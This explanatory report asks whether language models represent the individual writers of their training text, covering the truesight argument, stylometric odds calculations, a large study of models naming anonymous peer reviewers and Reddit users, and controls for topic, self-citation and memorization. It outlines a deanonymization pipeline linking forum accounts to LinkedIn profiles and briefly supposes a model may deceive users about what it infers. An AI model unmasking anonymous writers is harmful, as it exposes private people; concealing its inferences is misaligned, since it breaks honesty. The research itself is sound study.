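# Do language models internally represent who wrote their training text?

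## What it means for a model to represent an author

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it on a vast collection of documents by many people, including books, code, news, forum posts and scientific papers. The training data has no separate record of who wrote each document, so a writer's name is included only where it appears in the text, such as in a byline, signature or username. Yet the strongest models of late 2026 can often name the author of a passage they have never seen. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The model had no search, tools or writing samples, so the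 names came from parametric knowledge, meaning whatever a model can produce from its weights alone.

Whether a model internally represents the people who wrote its training text is a separate question from whether it can name them. Naming an author correctly is a behaviour that quite different processes inside the model could produce.

### Why a text predictor would track its author

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. In bits, the loss is 1 if that probability was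 one half and about 10 if it was one in a thousand.

The model processes text through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every text. Stored knowledge of a writer would therefore have to be in the weights, and a conclusion about who wrote the present passage would have to appear in the activations. After pretraining, the long first phase of training, developers tune the model to answer questions and follow instructions, a phase called post-training. Post-training can change what a model will state about a writer, so a model may represent the writer of a text even if it replies that it cannot tell who wrote it.

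Knowing the writer would help prediction because writers have habits. If a letter breaks off after "The outcome depends", the next word is probably "on", but less surely so if the letter is by Alexander Hamilton, who was fond of "upon". Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, give the general form of this argument. They treat a body of training text as a mixture of sources, so that the probability of a text w is

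P(w) = Σ_c P(c) · P_c(w)

where c runs over the sources, P(c) is how common a source is, and P_c(w) is the probability that this source would produce w. As more of the text arrives, sources that fit it badly lose weight and the predictions sharpen. Riechers and colleagues list "language, genre, author, and attitude" as successively finer things to settle. Their experiments, it should be said, involved no authors. In one, every training sequence recorded the flips of a single coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases, and nothing in the data identified the coin. The networks' loss fell with the length of the sequence much as the theory predicted. With very many coins, the excess uncertainty halves each time the sequence doubles in length.

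The same formula quantifies the incentive. Because the sum includes a term for the true writer, c, P(w) is at least P(c) · P_c(w). Taking logarithms shows that a predictor that weighs all writers correctly loses at most log₂(1/P(c)) bits over the whole text, compared with one given the writer's identity at the start. With 10,000 equally common writers, that limit is 13.3 bits, regardless of the text's length. A predictor that relies on everybody's average habits loses a little at token after token, and its total loss has no such limit. Training pushes a model away from that kind of loss. How far it pushes the model toward representing individual people is an empirical question, since learning grammar and subject matter probably reduces loss much more.

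Nobody appears to have measured well how much representing the author improves a model's predictions. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, a proposal on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, uses "truesight" for a model's capacity to infer hidden facts about an author. It suggests testing the effect directly by fixing the model's internal state to the wrong author and recording how much worse its predictions become. It mentions a figure of about 0.01 bits per character, but only as an illustration.

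The argument from prediction has two gaps. First, writers have favourite subjects as well as habits of phrasing, and both help next-token prediction, so there is no reason to expect training to keep them apart. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) describes a much simpler statistical model of conference papers, in which information about authorship significantly improved the prediction of a paper's words. That model accurately predicted what particular authors write about, which is content rather than style. Second, a writer is only an index, c, in the formula, and a model could adapt perfectly to somebody's habits without connecting them to a name.

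### How much one word is worth

Authorship attribution is the task of deciding who wrote a text. It is closed if the candidates are listed and open if anyone could be the author. Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author, without naming anyone. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, tested models of the GPT-4 generation on verification and on closed attribution with 10 or 20 candidates. Desai and colleagues set the open task, which is far harder.

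The arithmetic comes from stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, such as word frequencies and punctuation, to tell authors apart. Its classic study is by Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*. They took up the *Federalist* papers, essays that Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788. Twelve of the essays were in dispute between Hamilton and Madison. Sentence length was no help, at an average of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. But Hamilton used "upon" about 3 times per 1,000 words, and Madison about once in 6,000. Mosteller and Wallace favoured such filler words because their rates stay fairly steady from one subject to the next. The rate of a word like "war" depends on the topic, and they considered words of that sort dangerous as evidence. They combined the counts with Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

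final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed counts are if one candidate wrote the text than if the other did.

To illustrate the method with invented rates, suppose one writer uses "upon" 3 times per 1,000 words and everyone else uses it 0.2 times. Under a Poisson model, the standard one for counts of rare events, the probability of x uses is e^(−λ) λ^x / x!, where λ is the expected number. The probability that a 1,000-word passage contains three uses is 0.224 for that writer and 0.00109 for anyone else, so the likelihood ratio is 15³ × e^(−2.8), or about 205 to 1, in that writer's favour.

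If there are only two candidates, equally likely beforehand, the probability that the frequent user wrote the passage is 99.5%. With 10,000 equally likely candidates, it is about 2%, because if each of the other 9,999 people wrote a passage of this length, about eleven of them would use "upon" exactly three times by chance.

Open attribution therefore needs many cues. Likelihood ratios from independent cues multiply, so a second cue as strong as this one would raise the probability to 81%, and a third to 99.9%. Among 100 million candidates, the same three cues would give a probability of only 8%. The absence of a cue is also evidence. A 1,000-word passage without "upon" would count against the writer, with a likelihood ratio of about 16 to 1.

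Real text is harder to model than the example. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, points out that words do not occur independently of one another, so simple multiplication rests on a false assumption. He credits Mosteller and Wallace with checking how badly that assumption failed in their data. They also found that the Poisson model fitted Hamilton's use of "his" and "may" poorly, so they turned to a distribution that lets a writer's rate of using a word vary from piece to piece. Even with some 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, they could not treat the rates as known. They still concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed papers.

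This evidence, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between two writers, is the difference in loss between a predictor that assumes one of them and a predictor that assumes the other. Odds of 205 to 1 amount to 7.7 bits. Bringing one writer among 10,000 up to even odds would take 13.3 bits. A model that predicts many different writers well has therefore learned much of what attribution requires, apart from the writers' names.

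### Four claims about one writer

People who say a model "knows" an author may mean any of four things. Suppose a nurse has blogged for years under her own name.

The weakest claim is that the model can tell writing styles apart. Given two posts by one writer and a third by someone else, it can pick out the third. This is called verification, and it requires no specific knowledge of either writer. A somewhat different ability is attribute inference, guessing facts about a writer, such as age or occupation, from the text. The model might conclude that an unsigned post is by a middle-aged British hospital worker, and could do so even if none of her writing had been in the training data.

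A model can also have knowledge about a named person. Given her name, it can state where she trained and what she campaigns for. It could have learned all of this from news stories, without seeing anything she wrote. In the extreme case of Socrates, models can state a great deal about a man who left no writings from which to learn his style. Desai and colleagues measure something close to this knowledge when they give a model only a name or username, with none of the person's text, and have it rate how well it knows the person. This report calls that rating familiarity.

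The strongest claim is that the model has a style-to-name link, which lets it identify an author by name from her writing style. A correct attribution doesn't prove that this link exists, because the model can also reach the name by combining attribute inference with stored facts. Suppose an unsigned post reveals that its writer is a nurse in a particular town who objects to a particular hospital merger. The model could infer these attributes, recall the one public figure who fits them, and give her name without relying on how she writes. A model could also, in principle, link a style to the username of a prolific forum member without having any biographical facts about that person.

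### What would show that a model represents an author

Three kinds of evidence bear on these claims: correct answers, information that researchers can read from a model's activations, and information that the model demonstrably uses. Correct answers are the easiest to collect, but they show only that a model can do the task, not how it does it. Wrong answers are harder to interpret because a model may have information that no prompt has yet elicited, so *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* treats whatever a model can be prompted to reveal as a loose lower bound on what it has inferred.

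Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "represent", and sorted the uses into three levels. At the lowest, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. At the next, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that the rest of the system could use. At the highest, the system must actually use it. At the lowest level, a language model trivially represents authors, because any text carries some information about its author, and so do the model's activations from the first layer on. Baker and colleagues compare this to the retina, whose output contains information that identifies the object in view, though only later processing makes that information easy to read off.

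Harding proposes a stricter standard in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, with three conditions. The activations must bear information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Applied to authorship, the last condition covers pastiche. If a model represents Hemingway as an author, a good parody should put it into the internal state associated with Hemingway, and that state should lead it to wrongly name Hemingway as the author. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Both accounts require information and some form of use, and what follows relies mainly on those two conditions.

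A successful probe does not establish that a model's answers depend on what the probe found, because the model may hold information it does not use. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, compared models trained to match passages by the same author. The models shared a starting network, training data and loss, and differed only in how they scored two passages against each other. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions fitted to activations, recovered word length, punctuation and function-word frequency about equally well from all of them, and from an off-the-shelf model with no authorship training. Yet the right passage appeared among the top twenty results between 12% and 49% of the time, depending on the scoring method. These models were encoders, which turn passages into vectors and do not write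 text, and the probes targeted features of style rather than the identity of authors, but the same caution applies to probes for authorship in models that write text.

One very small network inferred what type of author had written a text, encoded that type in a readable form, and used it to generate more text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no labels for authors. The articles that the network then generated fell into the three types in nearly equal shares. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token recovered the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average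 for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time. But the three types differed only in their beliefs. The experiment included no individual authors, names or prose styles, and the evidence from real models is much less clear.

These distinctions lead to three views of the naming results. The first is that models represent individual writers. On this view, the weights contain something specific to how a person writes, tied to the person's name, that identifies them even when they write about a new subject. The second is that topic, incidental clues and memorized passages explain the results. For example, a reviewer who keeps recommending the same three papers can be identified regardless of their prose. The third is that models are sensitive to style but use it to infer kinds of writer, and reach a name only when one well-known person fits the kind. If the second view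 is right, accuracy should fall sharply once topic and clues are removed, whereas under the other two much of it should survive. The first and third views make different predictions about two writers of the same age, training and field. A model that represents individuals should tell them apart by name, while a model that represents only kinds should confuse them. Only the first view requires the model to have activations that are specific to one person across subjects and that its answer depends on.

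## The view that models know individual writers

Branwen and others who write about truesight hold that models know individual writers. Among them is Janus, a pseudonymous researcher known for work with base models, which have had no post-training. Proponents of this view think that a model infers the writer's age, nationality and sex from every text while predicting the next token, and that the same process identifies the writer by name if the writer has published enough.

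### The truesight argument

The argument starts from the incentive that next-token prediction gives models to track the author. *Truesight*, an essay proposing a benchmark for this ability, makes the strongest version of the claim, that nothing predicts the next token better than the writer's identity. It also argues that a good predictor can compress likely text into few bits, and that the shortest encoding of a text probably includes a description of its author.

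Taken literally, the premise is too strong, because grammar and subject matter probably help more than the writer's identity in predicting the next word. But the argument requires only that identity adds some information beyond grammar and subject matter, and that training is thorough enough to exploit a small gain.

The other half of the argument is that a model may have inferred more than it says. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* quotes the maxim "Sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Branwen gives several reasons why a prompt might not reveal an inference. The model may be unable to put it into words, much as people often cannot say what they noticed in a picture. It may have a reason to deceive the user, or nobody may have thought of the right question. *Truesight* adds that post-training may have taught the model that remarks about a stranger's background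 are rude. The essay therefore recommends offering fixed options and checking the probability the model assigns to each.

This makes the view hard to refute. If a wrong answer or a refusal never counts against it, prompting experiments can only raise the estimate of what models infer. An upper limit has to come from other evidence, such as the models' activations.

Janus measured such probabilities in GPT-4's base model. Given a forum comment by Branwen followed by the words "comment by", the model gave Branwen's name a probability of about 92%. Branwen was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on that forum. After a comment on the same post by a less prolific researcher, the model gave her name about 6%. That was still about 1,100 times the probability it gave her name after somebody else's comment there, a shift of about 10 bits. The broad topic cannot explain this shift, because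 the two comments being compared were on the same post.

### Writers who tested their own work

*Truesight* acknowledges that most evidence for the ability is anecdotal. One of the more careful anecdotes comes from Kelsey Piper, a journalist with a large body of published work. In April 2026 she gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column about a political television series, and it named her as the author. She then tried other genres and other companies' models, and described the results in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument.

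| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column on a television series (125 words) | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not reported |

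Piper had switched off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. She got the same answer through the API, the interface that programmers use, and a friend got it on his own computer. People who hold the truesight view find the change of genre especially striking. A school report and a fantasy novel contain little to point a reader to a policy journalist, and Piper had never published a film review. She thinks the model recognizes her by imperceptible tics in her prose.

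The test doesn't control for how readily Claude names Piper. One reader suggested that she is a likely guess because she is known for playing this very game with chatbots. By Bayes' theorem, a high prior probability would let weak evidence produce the right answer. Claude did name her wrongly at least once. When she pasted in messages by a friend with little public writing, it guessed two other members of the same Discord channel, including Piper. She attributes this to friends sharing habits of style, which would also fit the view that models infer kinds of writer.

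Other people's attempts had mixed results. When one reader of The Argument tried Piper's text, Claude at first named Alexander and Yglesias. He then noticed that most of the guesses came from a list of favourite writers in his account settings. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Tom Chivers repeated the result with a passage from his 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), but the book may well have been in the training data. Branwen's running bibliography, the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), lists further reports from 2026, including two in which Claude Opus 4.7 identified the forum writers Olli Järviniemi and Linch. Models from three companies recognized one blogger from new paragraphs, but none of them recognized his college application drafts from 2003. Another person counted four successes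 and four failures, and thought the successes came from subject matter.

Such reports can't establish a success rate, because the people who run the test on themselves tend to be prolific and successes are more interesting to report than failures.

### Private and recent texts

Desai and colleagues measured how often models identify authors correctly, a rate missing from the earlier evidence. They gave five models one text at a time, without tools, a list of candidate authors or writing samples to compare, and asked for the author's name, even if the model was unsure. Each model had to list features of the text with quotations, weigh them, and then state a name and a confidence level.

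Of the 18,677 texts in the test, 15,136 were reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference published a list of its reviewers, but never the reviews or who wrote each one. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study who had been the conference's program co-chair, ran this part alone and sent the models only the text. Another 398 private reviews came from six volunteers, four of them co-authors.

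The remaining texts appeared online after September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They consist of 1,559 peer reviews from 47 journals with open review, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words.

Desai and colleagues chose the date out of concern about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test texts in training. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff for pretraining only, and later text can enter during post-training, so they count a text as completely safe only if it appeared after the model's release. All the public texts appeared after the release of Opus 5.5, but about 8% predate OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 23% predate Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 28% predate DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest of the five, came out about ten days after the collection ended,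 so treating its scores on public texts as uncontaminated means relying on its stated cutoff of June 2026. Its score on the ICML reviews does not depend on that cutoff.

The researchers also removed direct clues to the writer's identity. They deleted bylines, bibliographies and acknowledgements from the papers, the reviewer's name from the public reviews, and biographical notes from the stories. They excluded Reddit comments that contained the username or linked to a personal page. They left citations in the body of papers and reviews, including those of the writer's own work. They ran nearly all queries through the API because, in an early trial, a coding tool had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written.

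The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person. For papers, any co-author counted.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Papers (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
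| Stories (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Public reviews (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The ICML figures count names as matching despite abbreviated first names or missing or extra middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 scores 50.2%. Even DeepSeek's 5.4% is far above chance, since a random pick from the conference's reviewer list would be right about once in 3,700 tries.

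The models scored low on public reviews because they could seldom name the person who had submitted a machine-written one. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector of AI-written text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as machine-written. On the rest, Fable 5.2 scored 39.3%. It scored 78% on reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, whose reviewers tend to be prominent.

Averages over texts also give more weight to writers who contributed many of them. Fable 5.2 named the right Reddit account for 31% of comments, but it identified only 26% of users even once. Its accuracy also varied widely between forums. It was 79% in a forum on the programming language C++ and 13% in one on anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained more heavily on programming forums.

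Fable 5.2 named authors more often when texts were longer, as multiplying likelihood ratios would predict. It named the author of 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words. However, these were different stories by different people, and the study did not shorten long texts to measure the effect on accuracy. Among the private reviews, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write. That gap may also reflect who wrote them, since all the meta-reviews came from two people.

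### Confidence and repeated runs

Stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 30% confidence are right 30% of the time. The Claude models tend to be underconfident. Across the public texts, Fable 5.2's average confidence was 17%, but 27% of its answers were right. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence was a useful guide to which of its answers were right. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the public texts, and 87% of those answers were right, which implies that only about 7% of its remaining answers were. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for Opus 5.5 and 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

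Repeated runs show the same split. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on the Reddit comments five times, and its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. Of the 1,240 comments with five valid answers, it got 310 right every time, 784 wrong every time, and only 146 right in some runs but not others. Its wrong answers were less consistent, and it gave the same wrong name in all five runs for just 94 comments.

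So most comments give the model either enough information to identify the right account or almost none. This is roughly what one would expect if the model could identify some individual writers but not others. A model that only placed the writer in a group and guessed a plausible member would probably be right some of the time on many more comments. The pattern does not show what the model is recognizing, because a writer who mentions the same software project in every comment would also lead it to the correct answer five times in a row.

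### When the model has a list of candidates

In a further test, Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the public list of ICML 2020 reviewers and told it to choose from them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had opted out of the public list, so the highest possible score was 84.1%. The model named the right person for about 90% of the reviews whose writers were on the list.

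This is the best evidence so far for the claim that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound. The list gives no information about how anyone writes or what they work on, so for at least a fifth of the reviews, the text and the weights together were enough to single out one person among thousands, even though the open question had not produced the name. Similarly, a person may be unable to recall an actor's name but recognize it at once in a cast list.

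The list also helps by ruling out everyone who did not review for the conference. If two specialists have similar interests and only one is on the list, the choice is easy. A test in which every candidate worked in the same narrow field would show how much of the gain came from recognizing the right person rather than from excluding others.

### Writing as someone from the username alone

If a model holds something specific to one person, it should be able to imitate their writing from their name as well as identify them from their writing. Desai and colleagues tested this on 565 Reddit accounts. They had Opus 5.5 write two comments in each user's style, given only the username and a forum name. Then they showed each comment to the model and asked who had written it. They sorted the accounts by whether Opus 5.5 had rated the name as familiar and whether it had identified the user from real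 comments.

| Opus 5.5 and the account | Accounts | Named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar, not identified | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Not familiar, identified | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Not familiar, not identified | 149 | 0 |

The model rated all the accounts in the top two rows as familiar, but it could recognizably imitate only those whose real comments it could also recognize. This suggests that imitation and recognition draw on the same stored material, as would be expected if the model linked writing styles to names.

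The test's weakness is that the same model wrote the imitations and judged them. If Opus 5.5 has a false idea of how somebody writes, it will put that idea into the imitation and then find it there. It might also have copied the person's favourite subjects and ignored their prose. Another possibility is that Opus 5.5 tends to name one prolific member for almost any comment in a small forum. That member would count as identified from real comments and would also appear to have been imitated well. Checking how often the model gives the same name to imitations of other members would help detect this. Judgments by readers who know the person's comments would be better still.

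### Identification by looking people up

Models can also identify people about whom their weights contain no information. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave models the resources that Desai and colleagues withheld. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts as a description of career, interests and demographics, with names, handles and other direct identifiers removed. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

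Lermen and colleagues also built a system that matches accounts against a fixed pool, without open-ended web searching. One model extracts identifying details from the posts. The system turns those details into vectors and retrieves the most similar profiles, and another model compares the best few and chooses one. The system makes a guess only if that model's confidence score passes a threshold. When the researchers set the threshold so that 99% of the matches were correct, the system linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. Retrieval without the comparison step linked 4.4%, and an older method that used no language model linked 0.1%. Matching people across film forums on Reddit was much harder, and only 2.8% were linked when 99% of matches had to be correct.

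These figures are better evidence of a risk to privacy than of models representing individual writers. The Hacker News agent worked from a summary that left out most of the original posts' wording. Lermen and colleagues say that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would, but at lower cost. Those signals are very different from the imperceptible tics Piper describes. The people in the main test were also easier to find than most, because they had linked their forum accounts to professional profiles and so were not trying hard to hide. The two studies' percentages can't be compared directly, because one study used a person's whole posting history and the other used a single text.

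### What the weights must contain

The ICML reviews had never been public, so Fable 5.2 cannot have memorized them. It named the right reviewer for about 8,400 of them, so its weights must contain enough information to identify those reviewers from unfamiliar text.

The information in the weights must also carry over from one kind of writing to another. A researcher's public record consists largely of papers, often with several co-authors, whereas one person writes a review, informally and for a handful of readers. Piper's novel and school report are a smaller example of the same difference. Holders of the truesight view interpret this carry-over as a grasp of the individual that doesn't depend on subject or form. But a writer's interests and opinions also carry over. Topic alone is sometimes enough to identify a paper's author, and reviewers who cite their own work are much easier to identify.

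It is less clear how the weights hold this information. The five models can all reason at length before they answer, so they may identify a writer by inferring facts about the person and recalling who fits them, as in the case of the nurse. The weights would then not need to represent how the person writes. Alternatively, a model might reach the name in a single pass through its layers, from an internal state that the person's texts reliably produce. Accuracy would be the same in both cases. Janus's result slightly favours the single pass, because the base model had to give Branwen's name as the next token, without reasoning first. But that result concerns only one writer, who is exceptionally prolific.

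The models' own explanations do not settle whether they know individual writers, because a true observation about a text need not be what led the model to its answer. Fable 5.2 attributed "Lost Child", a new story in *The New Yorker*, to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence. It gave sensible reasons, citing sentences without subjects, sentences beginning with "For", menacing speech without quotation marks, and the subject matter. Desai and colleagues also had a model with web search check factual claims in the other four models' explanations of ICML reviews, and it found support for 95.9% of the claims it could assess. But Piper noticed that Claude gave absurd reasons for correct answers, including a claim that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed.

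Outsiders can read the reasoning of only one of the five models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Desai and colleagues found mainly hedging and indecision there. It is also the only one whose weights anyone can download and study, and it named the right reviewer for just 5.4% of the ICML reviews.

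## The view that topic, clues and remembered passages explain the results

A model could name a reviewer without recognizing their writing style. Many research problems have only a few dozen people working on them. A review that objects to one assumption and asks for a comparison with two little-known papers may narrow the candidates to a handful, and an experienced editor could often guess which of them wrote it. A language model has read far more of the field than any editor. Sceptics about truesight think that this kind of knowledge and memorized text explain the naming results. If so, we don't need to suppose that the weights contain anything about an individual's style.

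One of Fable 5.2's correct answers, about a review for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, fits their description well. The reviewer mentioned being "primarily a wellbeing researcher". The part of the model's explanation that Desai and colleagues reproduce lists that remark, a specialist's reading of the Easterlin paradox (the finding that average happiness does not keep rising with national income over the long run), and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. According to the explanation, the economics left only a few specialists, and the language ruled out most of those. Even the language only placed the writer in a group, so the reasoning is the same as in the case of the nurse.

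### Knowing who works on a topic

Desai and colleagues measured how often a model names one of a paper's authors when given only the topic. They took 34 papers on language processing that appeared after Opus 5.5's training cutoff and that Pangram labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher who work on the problem, specifying that they were not asking who wrote the paper. For comparison, they gave it the full main text and asked for the most likely junior and senior authors. They counted a name as correct if it belonged to any of the paper's authors.

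| What Opus 5.5 saw | Senior researcher correct | Either name correct |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | 9% | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 41% | 53% |
| Full main text | 65% | 76% |

The title and abstract were enough for 18 papers, and the full text for 26. Knowing who works on what could therefore account for about two-thirds of the successes. The other eight could also come from clues other than style, because the full text still contained citations and described the datasets and earlier systems that a group had built on. But the authors wrote the title and abstract too, so their style may have contributed to the 53% success rate there. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals are about 37% to 69% for the title and abstract and 60% to 88% for the full text.

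Topic explains much less of the result for peer reviews than for papers. In a similar control on 789 public reviews, Opus 5.5 named the right reviewer for 2.0% when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and for 28.4% when given the review itself. The highest possible score with only the title and abstract was 87.3%, because the model gave one name per paper and some papers had several reviewers. The difference from papers is unsurprising, since the author of a paper necessarily works on its topic, whereas an editor can choose a reviewer from among everyone qualified to judge it.

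This result rules out the simplest version of the topic explanation, in which the model identifies the field and names a prominent member of it. The model could still be recognizing reviewers by the content of their criticisms. A review shows which comparisons its writer finds missing and which methods they distrust, and none of that appears in the abstract of the paper under review. Separating this content from style requires keeping the criticisms and changing the wording, as the rewriting experiments described later try to do. Desai and colleagues report no topic-only control for the ICML reviews, the stories or the Reddit comments.

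### Self-citations and other clues

Reviewers often ask authors to cite the reviewers' own work. Of the 1,559 public reviews, 106 cited something by the reviewer, and 82 of those citations included the reviewer's name. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 80% of reviews with a self-citation and 17% of reviews without one. The gap was about as wide for Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but narrower for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 60% and just under 10%.

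Fable 5.2's 17% score on reviews without a self-citation understates its ability, because those reviews include machine-written ones, whose submitters the models could seldom name. Excluding the machine-written reviews raises Gemini 4 Argon's score from 12.5% to 24.6%. The published totals imply that Fable 5.2's score would rise to about a third. They also imply that self-citing reviews accounted for only about a quarter of its correct answers, even though self-citation makes a reviewer easy to name.

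The citation doesn't explain the whole gap. People who have relevant work to cite have usually published more on the subject than those who don't, so a model is likely to be better at identifying them even without the citation. Deleting the citation from a review and testing the model again would measure the citation's effect directly. The gap is smaller for papers. Fable 5.2 named an author for 72% of papers that cite their authors' own work and 42% of the others.

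Citations can reveal who wrote a paper even if none of them is an obvious self-citation. In a 2003 study that Desai and colleagues cite, Hill and Provost identified who wrote a paper 40–45% of the time from citations alone. Desai and colleagues removed the bibliographies from the papers they used but left the citations in the text, so some of this information remained.

The view that clues explain the results is hard to refute, for much the same reason as the truesight argument. Nobody can list every clue in a text, so a sceptic can always attribute an unexplained success to a clue that went unnoticed. Researchers can test the view only when a sceptic names a particular clue, which they can then remove.

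### Remembered passages

A model may also name an author because it has memorized the passage along with its byline. The best-known test for memorized passages is the name cloze, which Chang, Cramer and colleagues introduced in *Speak, Memory* (2023). They took short passages from novels, each with one character's name and no other names, hid the name and asked the model to supply it. The context rarely shows whether a character is called Emma or Jane, so a model that often supplies the right name has probably memorized parts of the book. They concluded that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorized many books, especially those whose text appears often on the web.

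The name cloze tests whether a model has memorized a book. A model could fill in the missing name, Jane, from memory without being able to identify who wrote the sentence. Membership inference is a different test, which checks whether a text was in the training data at all, since a model may have been trained on a text without memorizing it. Later studies have adapted the name cloze by showing a model a published passage and asking for the author's name.

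Memorized passages are a serious problem for any test that uses famous books or quotations. They cannot explain the results on the unpublished ICML reviews, and they are unlikely to explain results on texts that appeared after a model's release. A model might still have memorized a phrase that the writer often repeats in other texts, which is difficult to distinguish from having learned the writer's style.

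### Twenty-seven novelists

In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) tried to separate memory from style. They took sentences of 20 to 50 words from three novels by each of 27 authors, including Charles Dickens, Virginia Woolf and Marie Corelli. They then fine-tuned several models (trained them further) to name the author of a single sentence. For each author, they trained the models on 540 sentences from each of two novels and kept the third novel for testing.

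The two largest models, Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Google's Flan-T5 XL, each identified the right author for more than half of the test sentences. They did better on new sentences from novels they had partly seen than on sentences from novels withheld entirely, so some of what they learned was specific to individual books. On the withheld novels, they were still about 6.5 times as accurate as chance.

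Hicke and Mimno also asked both models to name each sentence's author before any fine-tuning. Llama-3 was right for 33% of the sentences, and Flan-T5 XL for only one sentence in the test set. They conclude from this that Llama-3 draws on memory from pretraining, while Flan-T5 learns the authors' styles during fine-tuning.

Results for individual authors support the contrast. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 correctly identified the author of 88% of the sentences by Dickens and 1% of those by Corelli. After fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to 44% for Dickens and rose to 62% for Corelli. It had already identified 133 of the 134 Dickens sentences that it got right after fine-tuning. Its original accuracy was higher for authors with longer Wikipedia pages (a correlation of 0.65), but fame had no significant relation to its accuracy after fine-tuning. Hicke and Mimno suggest that fine-tuning overwrote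 some of what the model had memorized and used the capacity for authors it had little information about.

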